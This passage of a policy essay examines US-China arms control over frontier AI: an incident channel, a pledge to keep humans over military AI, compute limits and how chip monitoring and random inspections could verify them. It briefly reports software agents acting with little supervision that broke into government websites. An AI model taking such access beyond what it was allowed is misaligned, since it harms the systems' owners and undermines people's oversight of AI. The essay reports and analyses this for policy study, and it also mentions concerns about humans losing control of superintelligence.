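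| Joint control of development | Almost complete | Yes, and hard to reverse | A lot | Probably some |

In Kupchan's process, domestic checks on rulers matter from the start, but social orders and shared identity matter only in the later phases. The United States and China would reach those phases only under joint control of AI. So by Kupchan's reasoning, China's one-party government should be a bigger obstacle to most AI agreements than its economy or culture.

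### A channel for AI incidents

The two governments have already agreed to set up the least demanding arrangement, an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi decided to launch it when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The Biden administration had held one round of such talks, in Geneva in May 2024. The talks planned for September 2026 were to be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

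During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which give the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The American statement calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," schedules the next exchange "by November 2026," and says the channel is for "SI incidents." The Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," schedules the next exchange "in November 2026," and says the channel is for "AI incidents."

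The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence." The list of eight understandings in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, leaves this out and uses "AI" throughout. The texts are otherwise so similar that officials probably negotiated them together. Neither text defines an incident.

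US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, officials still had to settle how the channel would work. The Chinese account of that meeting mentions no session of the dialogue. Washington had not yet published its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

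The channel could still be useful. Veja mentions OpenAI's software agents, which act online with little supervision and broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. Washington could use the channel to say it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. Like a friendly gesture, the message would be more convincing if Washington made some sacrifice, such as handing over the agent's logs or letting Chinese specialists question the company's engineers.

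A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want American and Chinese officials to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. This does not require a common culture, but officials on both sides need to know whom to call and have permission to speak.

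### A ban on one use

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," in the White House's words. They set up no inspections, and probably could not have, because an inspector who studied a country's nuclear command system closely enough to confirm human control might also learn how to disable the system.

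The promise is fairly credible anyway, because no leader wants to lose this decision to a machine. Xi has an especially good reason to keep the promise, since he has concentrated control of the armed forces in his own hands. But because keeping it serves each leader's own interests, neither side can learn much from the statement about how the other would behave if restraint put it at a disadvantage.

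Trump and Xi discussed a wider ban in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He also said that such systems should not be autonomous "for major military actions," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second rule is narrower, since it covers only major actions rather than every military decision that involves AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

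No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain "under human control" but names no limits on military systems. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

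This ban would also be harder to keep than the one on nuclear decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. The United States is moving the same way. In September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In a war over Taiwan, a side that waited for human approval of each strike might lose aircraft and ships to one that didn't wait. A commander on either side could also break the rule without the other side ever finding out.

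### Limits on training and deployment

A limit on training would cap the computation used to train one model, or require outside testing above a certain amount. Frontier models need so many specialized chips that governments may be able to count the chips, much as they once counted missile silos.

A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. To finish such a model in 90 days, a developer would need this many H100s:

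10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

With cooling and other equipment, 32,000 of these chips use roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. A government would struggle to hide a data center of that size from satellites.

But a satellite can't show whether the chips are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in "Dual Use Deception" (2023) that arms control is hardest when civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Frontier AI has both features, so the conflict between monitoring and secrecy is especially sharp.

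Researchers have begun to design inspections that reveal less. In one approach, a developer declares what its chips are doing, and devices on the cables between them keep a protected record of the traffic. Inspectors then have the developer repeat the work declared for randomly chosen moments, in a secure facility that both governments trust. If the results don't match the record, the chips were doing something other than the declared work. The inspectors never take the model away, so the method resembles the scanner that identified Soviet missiles through their containers.

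Random checks can catch a cheater without examining all of its computing. Suppose a developer secretly uses 5% of its computing time for a banned model. Each random check has a 95% chance of missing it, but the chance that 60 independent checks all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Random checks work only for chips that inspectors know about, so a government with a hidden data center could pass every one.

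In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check whether a developer using thousands of advanced chips is complying with an agreement. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance, but that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) find that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, although some would need a large investment in monitoring equipment.

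Chinese officials are unlikely to accept American-made chips with built-in monitoring in their data centers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "back doors," after members of the US Congress had proposed location tracking for exported chips. China also wants to stop depending on American chips. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Washington licenses for sale there, as Chinese companies try to build their own. If China makes more of its own chips, American sales records will be less useful for estimating how many it has.

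A limit on computation would also weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Researchers at Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the model in the example with about 4,000 chips after two years. The governments would therefore have to keep negotiating lower limits.

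A limit on deployment would let companies offer a model only after evaluators had tested it. It would be almost useless once a developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with enough chips could then run a copy. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Xi encourages the practice and has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A deployment limit would therefore require China to give up one of its main ways of gaining influence through AI.

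None of these obstacles comes from differences in religion, ancestry, or which classes hold power. Two democracies in a close race would also have to find hidden chips and keep up with software improvements.

### Joint control of development

Under joint control, the two countries would build the most capable systems together or put them under a common authority. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946. Under its Baruch Plan, an international body would have owned or managed the most dangerous facilities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the new controls were in place.

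A joint AI laboratory would also have to decide what its system should value. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values," so American and Chinese staff would have to agree on what the system told users about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 or the status of Taiwan. They would need rules on who could use the system for surveillance or war. As in Kupchan's unions, someone would have to decide whose rules prevailed, so the pessimistic argument is close to right about a joint laboratory.

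Narrower joint work may be possible. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines how much different kinds of research might leak sensitive knowledge or help a rival build stronger systems. It finds verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable for cooperation. American and Chinese engineers could jointly design a monitoring device without agreeing on what any model should say about Taiwan.

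### How regime type could still matter

Even if social order and culture don't prevent limits on training, China's closed government might. Three of the six verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people. An American engineer who discovered a secret training run could go to a journalist, a lawyer or a member of Congress. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about one would risk prosecution for espionage, whose legal definition China broadened in 2023. Beijing would therefore probably learn more about American cheating than Washington would about Chinese cheating.

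Monitoring devices could make up for some of that difference, since the six methods are meant to overlap. American developers would also worry that inspectors might steal model weights or training methods worth billions of dollars, and the Pentagon would worry about exposing military projects that run on the same chips. An inspection system that satisfied American companies might also satisfy Chinese security officials, because both would want to prove compliance while revealing as little as possible.

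Xi could also abandon an agreement without winning a contested vote or answering a hostile press. But American policy on AI has not been stable either. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A treaty would be harder to drop, though President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate.

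Verification makes an agreement less dependent on such promises. If a government expels inspectors or unplugs monitoring devices, its rival can see that it is leaving the agreement and start to respond. That warning helps only if it comes early enough. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors need two months to notice cheating and the other country needs three more to catch up. The agreement can survive if a cheater needs six months to gain a decisive lead, but not if it needs four. The same condition applies to democracies and dictatorships, although a secretive government might delay detection.

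Each country could also punish the other for leaving a bargain. China wants advanced American chips and the equipment to make them, while American companies and their suppliers need Chinese minerals. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. This mutual dependence gives both leaders a reason to keep a bargain even without pressure from voters or courts. But both countries are trying to reduce their dependence, which would weaken the threat of punishment.

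The pessimists' argument about dominant groups is the hardest to answer. No ruling group in Moscow or Washington depended on intermediate-range missiles for its position at home. The Chinese Communist Party uses AI for censorship and surveillance, and an August 2025 government plan aims for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. In the United States, AI companies and chipmakers have become a large part of the stock market. Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value." Strict limits on training could threaten powerful people in both countries, which is how Kupchan expects integration to fail.

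The same groups also have reasons to want some limits. The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades making sure no rival organization can challenge it, so it has little to gain from software that nobody can control. American companies could lose their customers and face regulation after one serious accident. Where the limit falls also matters, because a cap on the few largest training runs would leave factories, hospitals and police forces with the systems they already use.

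American and Chinese leaders resist limits on frontier AI mainly because both want a lead in a technology they expect to bring wealth and military power, not because their societies differ. The two countries could therefore become more alike without becoming more willing to accept limits.

### Rules for developers at home

Each country already restricts its own AI companies. Kupchan would call these restrictions self-binding if a government used them to deliberately give up an advantage over its rival, but most of the existing rules require much less than that.

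California's law took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not limit how powerful a model can be. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In late November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, was still urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA.

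China has regulated generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer the public services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules do not cover research or internal use that never reaches the Chinese public, so a company could train a very powerful model without breaking them. A separate rule from November 2025 requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours.

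These rules are weak signals to a rival. Beijing would want to control what chatbots say about the party regardless of its rivalry with the United States, and California passed its law to protect the public, not to reassure China. But the rules could make an international agreement easier to carry out. A government can't report an AI incident to its rival if its own companies haven't disclosed it. The safety plans that developers publish under California's law also give Chinese officials information they would otherwise have to get by spying. China publishes lists of registered AI services, but these reveal little about how developers test for catastrophic risks.

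### Who favors an agreement, and who doubts it

Graham Allison stresses the civilizational differences between the two countries, yet in "The Path to AI Arms Control" (2023) he and former secretary of state Henry Kissinger urged the two governments to begin talks on limiting the most dangerous uses of AI. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided nuclear war by limiting their weapons while remaining enemies. Allison therefore accepts much of what the pessimist says about culture but rejects the conclusion that it rules out restraint over AI.

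The most ambitious detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ operations. By the earlier calculation, a run of that size takes only about 320 H100s for 90 days, far too few to find by satellite. Governments would therefore have to track chips and move even small clusters into monitored facilities. The plan relies on verification because Scher and colleagues assume the parties will not trust each other, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist.

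Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers such a treaty fanciful. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that once both governments take AI seriously enough to worry about its dangers, they will also see that a country that falls a few months behind may never catch up. Either could break out of the agreement too easily, and each would fear that the other was about to do so. He also warns against letting a dictatorship win the race, but his reasoning about breakout would apply to any two countries in a close race.

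Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect restraint to come mainly from fear. They think a state that saw a rival close to dominance would sabotage the rival's data centers, so each side would hold back to avoid an attack. Each government would need to know roughly what the other is building, but the two would not need trust or a common culture. A government could mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage, which is another reason to have an incident channel. Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer, and VOA reports that he wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a vastly more capable superintelligence.

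Chinese specialists are divided as well. After the May summit, a Fudan University (2026) assessment called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising." After Shenzhen, Wu Xinbo, head of Fudan's Institute of International Studies, wanted working teams to put the leaders' understandings into practice, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the summit would not change Washington's decision to compete with China. Asia Times (2026) reported that other Chinese commentators suspected Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead.

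American officials give them some grounds for suspicion. Days after Washington tightened its chip rules, Trump told the leaders assembled in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but, according to Frudd, also said that "whoever wins SI wins." Bessent called the military understanding a major achievement but said the United States "must stay ahead."

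A verified limit on training would conflict with that aim. If both countries stopped at their present level, the United States would keep its lead, and Chinese leaders would have little reason to agree. If the limit let China catch up first, Washington would give up the advantage that Trump and Bessent want to protect. Other countries would also have to take part, since companies can rent chips abroad. These countries are already joining rival groups, though Kazakhstan belongs to both. The Standard counts 26 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and 37 members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026.
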